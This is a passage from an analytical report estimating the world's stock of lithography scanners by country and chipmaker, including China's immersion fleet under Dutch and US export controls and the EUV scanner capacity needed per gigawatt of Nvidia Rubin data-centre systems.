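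Dividing the newer machines among countries by sales and the older ones by chipmaking capacity gives a better estimate. ASML sold about 1,660 new DUV machines from 2020 to 2025, assuming it sold about 30 used ones in each year without a published figure. The other 2,440 of its 300 mm machines are older, so SEMI's capacity shares for 2022 suit them better than its forecast for 2026. In 2022, South Korea had 25% of capacity, Taiwan 22%, Japan 13% and the Americas about 9%. If Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia together had another 9%, China had the remaining 22%.

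The table shows each approach's estimate of how many of ASML's 4,100 machines are in each country, with all machines in the Americas counted under the United States.

| Country | All sales | Sales without EUV or service | Wafer capacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,010 | 2,010 | 1,030 | 1,350 |
| South Korea | 1,090 | 960 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Taiwan | 1,180 | 320 | 860 | 670 |
| United States | 490 | 460 | 370 | 410 |
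| Japan | 150 | 180 | 490 | 390 |
| Elsewhere | 180 | 170 | 410 | 290 |

The estimates of China's machine count based on all sales and on wafer capacity are almost identical, but this is a coincidence. China's share of sales doubles when EUV and service are left out, so the agreement between the two estimates doesn't make a count of 1,000 machines more likely.

Machines installed in 2020 and 2021 affect the combined estimate twice, because they supplied some of the 2022 capacity. The estimate also assumes that every country buys the same mix of DUV classes. A country that mostly buys KrF and i-line machines gets more machines for its money, so its true number would be higher than the estimate.

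### Where Nikon and Canon machines concentrate

Intel probably has most of Nikon's immersion machines, since it once placed 80% of Nikon's ArF orders. At that share, Intel would have 140 of Nikon's 175 immersion machines, with perhaps 100 in the United States and 40 in Ireland and Israel. However, the 80% describes orders from a particular period, not machines now in use, and Intel may have moved or sold some since.

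Most of the other evidence suggests that Japan has a disproportionate share of Nikon's and Canon's machines. At the world average of 5.7 machines per 10,000 wafer starts, Japan's 12% of world capacity would need about 660 machines. ASML accounts for 180 of them by sales, or 390 by the combined estimate. Nikon and Canon would have to supply the other 270 to 480, which is 19% to 34% of their 1,400 machines for 300 mm wafers. Japan's share of their machines is therefore probably about twice its share of world capacity. That share would be lower if Japanese factories make chips with fewer layers than average.

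Canon's machines are more spread out than Nikon's immersion machines. Some are in Taiwan because TSMC ordered i-line machines. Makers of memory and power chips also buy from Canon, but Canon's sales figures don't show how many machines each country received.

This count excludes about 6,300 of the world's 11,800 DUV machines. They are ASML's 1,800 PAS 5500s, about 4,000 older Nikon and Canon machines, and 500 Chinese steppers. Nearly all the Chinese steppers are in China, and many of the other machines probably process 200 mm wafers in Japan, China, Taiwan, Europe and the United States.

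Second-hand machines may be going to the regions where 200 mm capacity is expected to grow fastest, since buyers there have more reason to import them. SemiMedia reports a forecast that, by 2026, 200 mm capacity would rise by 32% in Southeast Asia, 22% in mainland China (to more than 1.7 million wafers a month) and 7% in Taiwan. These figures don't show how many used machines each region bought.

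### The largest fleets outside China

ASML's biggest customers are the best starting point for ranking chipmakers. In 2021, two customers accounted for €12.5 billion, or 67%, of ASML's sales. Its sales in Taiwan and South Korea that year came to €13.6 billion, so the two were almost certainly TSMC and Samsung. By 2025, four customers each accounted for more than 10% of sales, and together they spent €20.0 billion, or 61% of the total. SK Hynix was probably the third, and the fourth could be Intel, Micron or one of the largest Chinese chipmakers.

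These totals include EUV machines and service, and ASML doesn't disclose how many DUV machines each customer owns. Each chipmaker's fleet is therefore estimated as a share of its country's machines. With Nikon and Canon machines included, South Korea has about 1,250 DUV machines for 300 mm wafers, Taiwan 900, Japan 700 and the United States 600. The shares in the table are assumptions based on the companies' relative size, so the ranges are wide.

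| Chipmaker | DUV machines outside China | Range | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 750 | 550–1,000 | 60% of South Korea's machines; some more in Texas |
| TSMC | 600 | 400–850 | Two-thirds of Taiwan's machines; some more in Japan and the United States |
| SK Hynix | 500 | 350–650 | 40% of South Korea's machines |
| Intel | 400 | 250–550 | Half of the American machines, plus 100 in Ireland and Israel |
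| Micron | 350 | 250–450 | Smaller shares in Taiwan, Japan, Singapore and the United States |
| Kioxia | 230 | 150–350 | A third of Japan's machines |

Samsung probably has the largest fleet because it makes DRAM, flash memory and processors in very large volumes, but its range overlaps with TSMC's, so TSMC could be ahead. Taiwan's total is particularly uncertain, and TSMC would have more machines than the table suggests if its factories need more DUV passes per wafer than the world average. Kioxia probably has a smaller share of Japan's immersion machines than of the country's KrF machines, because it makes flash memory, which needs few of the finest patterns.

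Taiwan's UMC and America's GlobalFoundries, which make chips for other companies on older processes, also own substantial DUV fleets. So does Texas Instruments, which makes analogue chips. These companies matter less for AI processors, but a count by country has to include their machines.

### Estimates by country

The ranges below are for the end of 2025 and run roughly from the lower to the higher of the sales and capacity results. They are wider where those results happen to agree, and Taiwan's upper limits allow for its more advanced processes. The estimates assign Japan twice its capacity share of Nikon's and Canon's non-immersion machines and divide the rest among other countries in proportion to capacity. They also assign Japan all of Nikon's immersion machines outside Intel.

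E marks a figure based mainly on published sales or fleet evidence, and A marks one allocated by estimated shares. The figure for China's recent immersion purchases is marked E because it comes from China's reported share of system sales, with no EUV sales to subtract, although it still depends on the assumption of an average mix of machines.

| Country | New ASML immersion machines, 2020–2025 | Immersion machines in use, all makers | DUV machines in use for 300 mm wafers, all makers |
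|---|---|---|---|
| China | 290 (E) | 500, range 390–760 (A) | 1,600, range 1,300–2,250 (A) |
| South Korea | 140 (A) | 380, range 300–450 (A) | 1,250, range 1,000–1,450 (A) |
| Taiwan | 50 (A) | 260, range 120–400 (A) | 900, range 550–1,300 (A) |
| United States | 70 (A) | 250, range 200–350 (A) | 600, range 450–750 (A) |
| Japan | 25 (A) | 190, range 100–250 (A) | 700, range 500–900 (A) |
| Elsewhere | 25 (A) | 150, range 100–220 (A) | 450, range 300–600 (A) |
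| World | 600 (E) | 1,725, range 1,500–2,000 (E) | 5,500 (E for ASML's 4,100; the rest is a rough estimate) |

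## DUV machines in China

China had about 400 immersion machines at the end of 2025, nearly two-thirds of them bought in the previous four years. Counting all classes, it had about 1,400 DUV machines that can handle 300 mm wafers. Both figures are lower than the estimates of 500 and 1,600 obtained by dividing up the world total, but within the ranges of those estimates. The lower figures are more trustworthy because China is the only country for which ASML's sales by class are partly public.

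### The 1,400 machines of 2023

The only company figure for the Chinese fleet comes from an interview with ASML's China president, Shen Bo. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) reports his forecast that the company's installations there would reach almost 1,400 by the end of 2023. That total includes metrology machines, so the number of scanners was lower.

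News reports misstated a second figure from the same interview. Shen said ASML hoped to be able to build 600 DUV machines a year for the whole world, but the reports said he predicted that China would have 600 by the end of 2025. An ASML representative confirmed that this was a mistranslation, according to a correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). ASML sold 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025.

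According to the same article, presumably most of the 1,400 were metrology tools and China had fewer than 600 lithography machines in 2023. That is hard to believe, because ASML sold China about 300 lithography machines in 2022 and 2023 alone (calculated below), which would leave fewer than 300 for the 34 years from its first delivery there in 1988 to 2021.

ASML's recent sales give a better estimate of the split. Metrology and inspection tools made up 39% of the systems it sold in 2025. If the Chinese fleet had the same mix, about 850 of the 1,400 systems were lithography machines. The true number was probably higher, because ASML sold lithography machines for many years before it had much of a metrology business. If metrology and inspection tools made up 20% of the fleet, the number would be 1,120.

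ASML sold China about 430 more lithography machines in 2024 and 2025. Adding these to the estimate for the end of 2023 gives 1,280 to 1,550 machines at the end of 2025. The midpoint, less a few retirements, is about 1,400. Shen's total for both kinds of machine is also about 1,400, but the match is a coincidence.

Some of those are PAS 5500s. If China has 10% to 20% of the world's 1,800 PAS 5500s, subtracting them leaves roughly 1,130 ASML machines for 300 mm wafers. Nikon and Canon machines add perhaps 250, bringing the total to just under 1,400, with a range of 1,100 to 1,700.

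If Shen used "installed" to mean every machine ASML had ever installed in China, about 5% of the scanners may no longer be in use. But ASML may not have counted second-hand machines that Chinese factories have bought. Both errors are probably smaller than the uncertainty about metrology tools.

### ASML's sales to China by class

The best evidence on China's recent purchases is *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from ASML and four other equipment makers. The report gives China's share of the lithography units ASML sold in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Multiplying each share by ASML's worldwide unit sales that year gives the number of machines sold to China. "Other DUV" here covers dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines.

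| Year | Immersion sold worldwide | China's share | Immersion to China | Other DUV sold worldwide | China's share | Other DUV to China | Total to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81 | 26% | 21 | 224 | 36% | 81 | 102 |
| 2023 | 125 | 45% | 56 | 271 | 52% | 141 | 197 |
| 2024 | 129 | 70% | 90 | 245 | 64% | 157 | 247 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 131 | 68% | 89 | 148 | 64% | 95 | 184 |
| Four years | 466 | 55% | 256 | 888 | 53% | 474 | 730 |

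The committee also gives China's share of all ASML lithography machines, including EUV, as 29%, 44% and 59% in those years. The totals in the table are 30%, 44% and 59% of ASML's sales, so the shares and the unit sales are consistent.

The committee's annual data end in 2024. The 2025 figure for immersion machines comes from an estimate by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), reported in WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) ("Bulk purchase"). CTS estimated that China bought 90 machines of the NXT:1980i type in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The 2025 figure for other DUV machines assumes that China's share stayed at 64%.

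WinFuture cautions that ASML's published figures can't confirm the CTS numbers, but those figures can show whether the numbers are plausible. China spent about €8.1 billion on ASML machines in 2025. At €72 million each (a price derived below), 89 immersion machines would cost €6.4 billion. The other 95 machines would cost €1.1 billion at an average of €12 million, and metrology tools might add €0.4 billion. The total would be €7.9 billion, within 3% of the actual spending.

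China's spending on machines fell by about €0.8 billion from 2024 to 2025, and 62 fewer KrF, i-line and dry ArF machines would account for the whole drop. Chinese factories seem to have bought fewer machines for older chips but as many immersion machines as before.

Several publications repeat the 70% share for 2024, but they don't independently confirm it. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, multiplies 70% by ASML's 129 sales to get "close to 90" machines, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The CTS estimate of 90 for the same year may well be based on the same data. The report also attributes all the purchases to "Chinese entities", whereas the committee's table covers sales to China, which could include sales to foreign-owned factories there.

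### Separating the classes with customs data

Customs records offer another way to count immersion machines. They list the number and value of imported machines under broad headings that don't distinguish immersion from other classes. But an immersion machine costs about six times as much as the average of the other DUV machines, so the average value depends mostly on how many of the machines are immersion:

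I = (V − N × p) / (q − p)

I is the number of immersion machines, N is the number of machines of all classes, and V is the total value of those N machines. Immersion machines have an average price of q, and the others have an average price of p.

ASML's sales to China in 2024 make a good test, because the committee's share already gives an answer of 90. The steps are:

1. The number of machines, N, was 247.
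2. China accounted for 41% of ASML's €21.8 billion in system sales, or €8.9 billion. Removing about €0.4 billion for metrology tools leaves €8.5 billion for V.
3. At 2025 prices, the other DUV machines in ASML's 2024 sales cost an average of €13 million each, which gives p.
4. ASML's average price for an immersion machine in 2025 was €79 million, which gives q.
5. I = (8,500 − 247 × 13) / (79 − 13) = 5,289 / 66 = 80.

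The result is 10 machines too low, probably because the average price of €79 million is too high for China. That average includes newer models that ASML could no longer sell there. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* gives a similar general price of close to $90 million. According to CTS, China paid more than €11.6 billion for 179 machines, or about €65 million each. The estimate would be 102 machines at that price and 90 at €72 million.

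So a price uncertainty of €7 million either way changes the answer by about 10%, even when the number and total value are known. Real customs data are also harder to interpret, because a large machine can arrive in several consignments and may cross the border months before ASML recognises the sale. Spare parts can inflate the value if they fall under the same heading as complete machines.

Overall trade figures are much less useful because they include everything the Netherlands sells to China, so they can't be converted into a number of scanners. Dutch shipments to China rose 29.5% in October 2023 from a year earlier, even as trade between China and the EU declined, the South China Morning Post reported, citing Chinese customs data. An analyst quoted in the article attributed the rise to companies trying to buy from ASML before controls took effect.

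Nikon's accounts limit the possible error from Japanese exports. Nikon sold 18 immersion machines worldwide in the four years to March 2026, including refurbished ones. Even if all of them went to China, they would make up less than 5% of the Chinese immersion fleet. Japanese customs data would be more useful for KrF and i-line machines, since Canon doesn't say how many of those it sells in China.

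### Which models China could buy, and when

The Netherlands has banned exports of EUV machines to China since 2019, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The rules for immersion machines changed in stages.

| Date | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Dutch export licence required; ASML obtained licences to ship until the end of the year | NXT:2000i and later |
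| October 2023 | New US rule announced, requiring an American licence for certain advanced factories | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| January 2024 | Deliveries under the 2023 Dutch licences end | NXT:2000i and later |
| 7 September 2024 | Dutch export licence required, with approval still possible | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |

All these models can resolve 38 nm or close to it. They differ more in overlay, which matters for multi-patterning. WinFuture lists an overlay of 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980i, and Tom's Hardware lists 1.3 nm for the newer NXT:2100i. The first Dutch rule therefore stopped China from buying the machines best suited to multi-patterning but still let it buy the NXT:1980i, which is also capable of it.

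The South China Morning Post reported that the US rule of October 2023 would restrict shipments of the NXT:1980Di to China by removing the minimum share of American content that a foreign machine needed to fall under US law. But according to the House committee, the requirement applied in practice only to a select set of advanced factories, such as SMIC's 7 nm lines. Other Chinese buyers could still order the machine for older processes.

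#### Buying ahead of the rules

China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because of the new Dutch rule. Li (2023) reported that ASML could still fulfil signed contracts for the NXT:2000i and later models until the end of the year, which gave customers a deadline.

Old orders were another reason, perhaps the larger one. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that most of the 2023 shipments to China filled orders placed in 2022. ASML had met well under half of Chinese demand over the previous two years because it couldn't build enough machines. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, it sent more machines to China. Much of that year's surge was therefore late delivery of machines that Chinese factories had wanted anyway, although customers may have placed some of the 2022 orders because they expected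 controls.

Stockpiling is a better explanation for 2024. The House committee found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. China's share of ASML's system sales was 49% in the first half of 2024 and 41% for the full year, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026). So it must have been below 41% in the second half, when the Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:1980i began.

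The tripling also lets us check the CTS count by model. If China bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024, it would have bought 30 to 35 in 2023. It bought 56 immersion machines that year, which leaves 21 to 26 of other models. CTS counts 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i machines delivered to China in all years, and most of those would have arrived in 2023, just before the ban. The two sources agree well, although one covers orders and the other deliveries.

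ASML's sales in China rose from €7.3 billion to €10.2 billion in 2024, although Shen had expected the new controls to affect 10% to 15% of its business there. Chinese factories replaced the banned models with older ones and bought far more of them.

The licence requirement of September 2024 had little effect on the number of machines China bought. If CTS is right, China bought 89 NXT:1980i machines in 2025, the first full year under the rule, one fewer than in 2024. The Dutch government must have approved most of the shipments. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* also describes the NXT:1980Di as still available to China under Dutch controls.

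#### The fall in 2026

China's purchases dropped in early 2026. Its share of ASML's system sales fell from 36% in the last quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported a share of about 14% for the second quarter.

China bought about €1.2 billion of machines in the first quarter of 2026 and €0.9 billion in the second, compared with an average of €2.0 billion a quarter in 2025. If immersion machines again made up about 79% of the spending and cost €72 million each, China received about 13 in the first quarter and 10 in the second. The half-year total of 23 is roughly half the 2025 rate and would bring the immersion fleet from 400 to about 425 by the middle of 2026.

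ASML predicted the drop in October 2025, when chief executive Christophe Fouquet said he expected Chinese demand to "decline significantly" from its very strong level in 2024 and 2025, according to GPS Daily's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts stable profits, warns on China* (2025). No new export rule in the table explains the drop. Factories that had bought years of equipment in advance needed to buy less, and ASML's fast-growing sales elsewhere lowered China's share further.

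China's spending with ASML recovered to about €2.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including service, compared with a quarterly average of €2.4 billion in 2025. That was still only 23% of ASML's sales because the total had grown so much. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales for the whole year and that Fouquet described Chinese demand as strong. The 14% was therefore a low point in an uneven year, and a forecast based on it would undercount sales to China by dozens of machines.

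More deliveries may have followed. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee, wrote in April that ASML planned to begin shipping some of its DUV machines to China as soon as the autumn. ASML was already selling DUV machines there, so he presumably meant a particular model or set of orders.

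### How many immersion machines are in China

The published estimates for the whole immersion fleet are close to each other.

| Source | Date of estimate | Immersion machines in China |
|---|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute | April 2026 | "Several hundred" |
| CTS, reported by WinFuture | Early 2026 | 343 delivered since 2012 |
| @lithos_graphein | November 2026 | About 350 in operation |
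| World total divided by country | End of 2025 | 500 (390–760) |
| Combined estimate, explained below | End of 2025 | 400 (330–500) |

Only CTS gives a breakdown by model. Its analysis, which *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) dates to September 2026, lists 270 NXT:1980i, 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i machines. These total 298 (WinFuture gives 296), so about 45 of the 343 must be other models. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) singles out the 270 in its headline as able to make 7 nm processors.

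The figure of 350 comes from *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by an anonymous engineer who has worked in lithography for 30 years. It is so close to the CTS count, published two months earlier, that it may be the same estimate rounded up. *Lithography War* values the machines at over $25 billion and argues against the MATCH Act, a US bill that would ban sales of immersion machines to China and could end ASML's servicing of those already there.

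The count for recent years is fairly certain. ASML sold 256 immersion machines to China from 2022 to 2025, according to the table of its sales. It sold another 149 worldwide in 2020 and 2021. If China received 20% to 26% of those, or 30 to 39 machines, its total for the six years is about 290. The earlier estimate from China's spending used different data and also came to about 290.

The disagreement is about machines sold before 2020. Subtracting 290 from the CTS total leaves about 50 of them in China. That would be about 5% of the roughly 950 machines from that period in ASML's immersion fleet, but China had around 22% of the world's 300 mm wafer capacity in 2022. A 22% share of those machines would be about 210, which would bring China's total to about 500.

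Both figures for the older machines seem unlikely. Chinese chipmakers used few immersion layers before 2020, so they would have had a smaller share of these machines than of capacity. But Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC already ran large factories in China, which could account for most of the 50 older machines. CTS may have left out foreign-owned factories, since WinFuture says the 343 machines belong to Chinese chipmakers, though it also says they were delivered to China. A share of about 12%, or 110 older machines, brings the total to 400.

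### Which companies have them

No public source gives the number of immersion machines at each company in China. The House committee names ASML's customers there but doesn't say how many machines each one bought. The revenue figures it gives help estimate how the machines are divided among those companies.

In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment and services to Chinese companies that were on a US restriction list at the time. That was about 27% of its sales in China. The largest of these companies were SMIC and the flash memory maker YMTC. If the restricted companies had a similar share of the 400 immersion machines, they would have a little over 100. Most would be at SMIC, since making flash memory requires fewer of them.

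SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn also came under restrictions in December 2024. The committee describes them as part of a network of factories working with Huawei, and all three were among ASML's top 30 customers in China from 2022 to 2024. ASML and the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron together earned 9% of their 2024 revenue from Chinese companies that were restricted at the time of sale. The share rises to 19% when it includes companies restricted later, up to February 2025.

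If the ten-point figure also holds for ASML alone, the companies added later spent about €2.8 billion with it in 2024. If they bought the average mix, that would include about 25 immersion machines. Some probably went to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, which the committee also counts as restricted. Another Huawei-linked company, Pengxinwei (PXW), had been on a list since 2022. Allowing for purchases in other years, a reasonable guess is that the Huawei-linked factories have about 45 machines.

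CXMT's immersion fleet can be estimated from its projected output. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that CXMT will start processing around 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, or about 11,700 a day, up from 40,000 a month in 2020. CXMT prints its finest layers with immersion multi-patterning. If each wafer needs 15 to 25 immersion passes and each machine completes 4,000 passes a day, CXMT would need 44 to 73 machines. It would have had to own most of them by the end of 2025 to meet that date.

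| Owner | Immersion machines in China, end of 2025 | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 90 | 60–140 | Share of ASML's 2024 revenue in China |
| CXMT, including its Beijing affiliate | 60 | 40–80 | Projected wafer output |
| Huawei-linked factories (SwaySure, PST, PXW, SiEn) | 45 | 20–80 | Revenue from companies restricted later |
| Hua Hong | 30 | 15–50 | Guess; mostly older processes |
| YMTC | 15 | 10–30 | Guess; flash memory needs few immersion layers |
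| Foreign-owned factories | 55 | 30–90 | Assumed wafer output |
| Other Chinese companies, or unassigned | 105 | – | Subtraction |
| Total | 400 | 330–500 | Sales, plus a share of older machines |

The large unassigned group reflects how little is known about who owns the machines. It includes machines at smaller contract chipmakers and research centres, and any that the companies above own beyond the numbers estimated for them.

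The companies' legal structures add to the uncertainty. The committee lists the Beijing memory company CXJD separately from CXMT, although both belong to the same parent and support each other's work. SMIC also buys through separate companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. A count based on the names on purchase orders could easily split one group's machines among several owners.

#### Foreign-owned factories

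SK Hynix probably has the most immersion machines of any foreign company in China, because it makes DRAM in Wuxi. If that factory starts 180,000 wafers a month and each needs 15 to 20 immersion passes, it has 22 to 30 machines. Samsung's flash memory factory in Xi'an would need only about eight, even at 200,000 wafers a month, if each wafer takes five immersion passes, though Samsung may have a few more for newer products. TSMC makes 16 nm and 28 nm logic in Nanjing and might have five to ten. A handful at other foreign-owned factories would bring the foreign-owned total to around 55.

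These wafer volumes and pass counts are assumptions, so the total could be wrong by half. Still, leaving out 55 foreign-owned machines would lower the count for China from 400 to 345, almost exactly the CTS figure. The gap between the two estimates could therefore be due entirely to whether they include foreign-owned machines.

#### Machines bought and machines running

Some of the machines in China may not be in use. WinFuture notes that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the more capable immersion machines are operating. Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* ("China hoards ASML technology") reports that the stockpile should last for several years of expansion, which suggests that some machines are not yet on a production line. If a quarter of the 179 machines bought in 2024 and 2025 were in storage at the end of 2025, about 45 machines, or 11% of the fleet, were idle.

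The buyer's stated purpose is also an unreliable guide to what a machine prints. The House committee warns that companies can move equipment bought for older processes to another factory or use it for more advanced chips. An NXT:1980i ordered for 28 nm production has the same optics as one on a 7 nm line. An estimate of the maximum number of advanced chips China could make should therefore include all 400 machines, while an estimate of current output should exclude machines in storage or used for memory and older logic.

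## How much scanner time AI chips take

One formula converts a number of wafers into a number of scanners:

M = W × P / C

The number of scanners of a given class that a factory needs is M = W × P / C, where W is the number of wafers it makes a year, P is the number of exposure passes each wafer needs on that class of machine, and C is the number of passes one machine completes in a year. A factory that makes 1 million wafers a year with 20 EUV passes each needs 40 EUV machines if each machine completes 500,000 passes a year. Solving the formula for W gives the number of wafers a known fleet can print in a year. C is the hardest input to estimate because machines in factories run far below their rated speeds.

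### One gigawatt of Rubin systems

In March 2026, Patel estimated that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Printing these wafers takes about 2 million EUV passes, or a year's work for three and a half EUV machines.

Patel gave the calculation only for the 3 nm wafers, at 20 EUV passes each. Figures for the other wafers come from published layer counts. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* gives up to 14 EUV layers for TSMC's 5 nm process, and Harchandani gave an average of five EUV exposures for DRAM in 2025.

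| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 14 | 84,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 5 | 850,000 |
| Total | 231,000 | – | 2,034,000 |

The total agrees with Patel's 2 million. DRAM contributes 42% of it, even though each DRAM wafer needs only a quarter as many EUV passes as a 3 nm wafer. DRAM is also the least certain part of the total, which would be 1.7 million with three passes per DRAM wafer and 2.4 million with seven.

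The figure of 20 passes for 3 nm depends on the version of the process. TSMC's first version, N3B, was expensive, and its successor, N3E, has far fewer EUV layers, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Rubin uses N3P, a later version. Harchandani's average of 19 to 21 for logic at 7 nm and below is consistent with that figure, but it can't describe every wafer in that group, because TSMC's first EUV process had at most four EUV layers and 5 nm has at most 14. The average probably describes the newest processes, so applying it to all advanced wafers would overstate the load on the scanner fleet.

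Chiam and colleagues calculated that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs in 2026 by taking a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones, which works out to 6.4 GPUs per wafer. A wafer has the area of about 82 full fields, so this figure presumably allows for the CPUs and network chips that go with each GPU. At that rate, the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt yield about 350,000 GPUs, or one per 2.9 kilowatts, which also covers the GPU's share of everything else in the data centre. One EUV machine therefore supports about 100,000 Rubin GPUs a year, including their memory. The article by Chiam and colleagues comes from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, so its agreement with his figures shows only that the two are consistent.

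The EUV machines are a small part of the cost of a gigawatt. Patel put the price of three and a half machines at $1.2 billion and the price of the finished gigawatt at about $50 billion.

Future wafers will need more passes. Harchandani expected advanced logic to average 25 to 30 EUV exposures per wafer by 2030 and DRAM 7 to 10, counting each High-NA exposure as two. The same 231,000 wafers would then need 2.6 to 3.4 million passes, although the chips from each wafer should also do more work.

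### How many passes an EUV machine completes

Patel assumed that a machine prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to 591,000 passes a year. His rounded figure of three and a half machines implies about 570,000. A TWINSCAN NXE:3800E running nonstop at its rated 220 wafers an hour would complete 1.93 million, more than three times as many.

ASML's own data show that real output is far below the ratings. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides, gives the total number of wafers exposed on EUV machines and the number of machines shipped. The table divides each year's exposures by the average of the total machines shipped by the start of that year and by its end.

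| Year | EUV wafers exposed | Average machines shipped to date | Passes per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 million | 40 | 150,000 |
| 2020 | 16 million | 69 | 232,000 |
| 2021 | 33 million | 106 | 311,000 |
| 2022 | 52 million | 154 | 338,000 |

These figures must count a wafer each time it goes through a machine. If they counted each wafer once, chipmakers would have run 4.3 million wafers a month through EUV machines in 2022, more than the 2.4 million a month that Harchandani forecast for all advanced logic and DRAM in 2025.

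*Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) uses ASML's figures to calculate an average of 904 passes a day per machine in late 2022, or fewer than 40 an hour. It concludes that the machines either sat idle more than 60% of the time or ran very slowly because of high doses. But the average includes machines that customers had received but not finished installing. Allowing six months for installation raises the 2022 figure from 338,000 passes a year to about 410,000.

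Individual machines also varied widely around the average. Maas and colleagues counted 51 machines that each exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2022, so a third of the fleet did at least half the work. The other 103 machines averaged no more than about 257,000. Many of those were probably new, old or on development lines. Only 15 machines passed 500,000 in 2021, and one in 2020.

An average of 570,000 in 2026 is plausible given that trend. Chipmakers have since installed faster models and bought upgrades for older ones. ASML earned €3.3 billion from servicing and upgrading machines in the third quarter of 2026, €400 million more than it had forecast, Dassen said in *ASML Holding NV Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

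#### Why the rating is three times too high

Older models account for part of the gap. ASML rates the NXE:3400B at 112 wafers an hour, the NXE:3400C at 135 and the NXE:3600D at 160. Going by the years of sale, about 85 of the 300 installed machines are NXE:3400s or older. Another 135 or so are mostly NXE:3600Ds, and the remaining 80 or so are mostly NXE:3800Es. The average rating across all 300 is about 165 wafers an hour.

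Dose probably matters even more. ASML's current ratings assume 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and chipmakers don't publish the doses they use. The NXE:3400C prints 135 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's next for EUV* gives 170 for machines of that generation, apparently at the older standard of 20 millijoules, so the extra 10 millijoules add about 5.5 seconds per wafer. At that rate, the machine would print about 83 wafers an hour at 60 millijoules, 38% fewer than at 30, and about 55 at 100 millijoules, a level Chen considers possible.

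The table applies these adjustments one after another, assuming a dose of 60 millijoules.

| Condition | Passes per machine per year |
|---|---|
| NXE:3800E at its rated speed, never stopping | 1,930,000 |
| Average rating of the whole fleet | 1,450,000 |
| Dose of 60 millijoules instead of 30 | 900,000 |
| Running 90% of the time | 810,000 |
| Patel's estimate | 570,000 |

The remaining gap of about 30% has several likely causes. Machines wait for wafers, print test wafers and stop for mask changes. ASML rates the NXE:3800E with a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source, and a dirty collector delivers less light. Patel's 90% uptime figure may also be too high for older machines. Semiconductor Engineering reported some years ago that uptime averaged 85%, with only the best tenth reaching 90%.

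### What the whole EUV fleet could support

At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the roughly 300 EUV machines in place at the start of 2026 could support about 86 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year if they made nothing else. This estimate depends heavily on how many passes each machine completes.

| Basis for passes per machine | Passes per day | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 300 machines |
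|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet average in late 2022 (Chen) | 904 | 6.1 | 50 |
| Patel's assumption for 2026 | 1,565 | 3.5 | 86 |
| Best week of any machine by mid-2022 | 2,900 | 1.9 | 159 |

The last row is too high as a forecast, since no fleet matches the pace of its best machine in its best week, but an inspector can use it as an upper limit on what a factory could have made. High-NA machines barely affect these results. ASML says customers had run just over 400,000 wafers on them by the end of 2025, which one ordinary machine would process in less than a year at Patel's rate.

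The 86-gigawatt estimate also depends on any machine being able to print any wafer, but the machines belong to companies that make different kinds of chips. Each gigawatt requires about 2.0 machines for logic and 1.5 for DRAM. TSMC's 165 machines could print the logic for about 80 gigawatts. SK Hynix and Micron together have about 37 machines, and Samsung has 60. If Samsung uses half of its machines for DRAM, the three companies could make enough DRAM for only about 46 gigawatts. Samsung could raise that to about 66 by using all its EUV machines for DRAM. To reach 86, chipmakers would have to install more EUV machines in memory factories.

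Chiam and colleagues attribute the shortage of 3 nm wafers to a lack of cleanroom space, the factory floor with filtered air where the equipment stands. TSMC can't add machines until it builds more cleanrooms, so scanners don't limit output today. Patel expects ASML's production of EUV machines to become the limit by 2028 or 2029.

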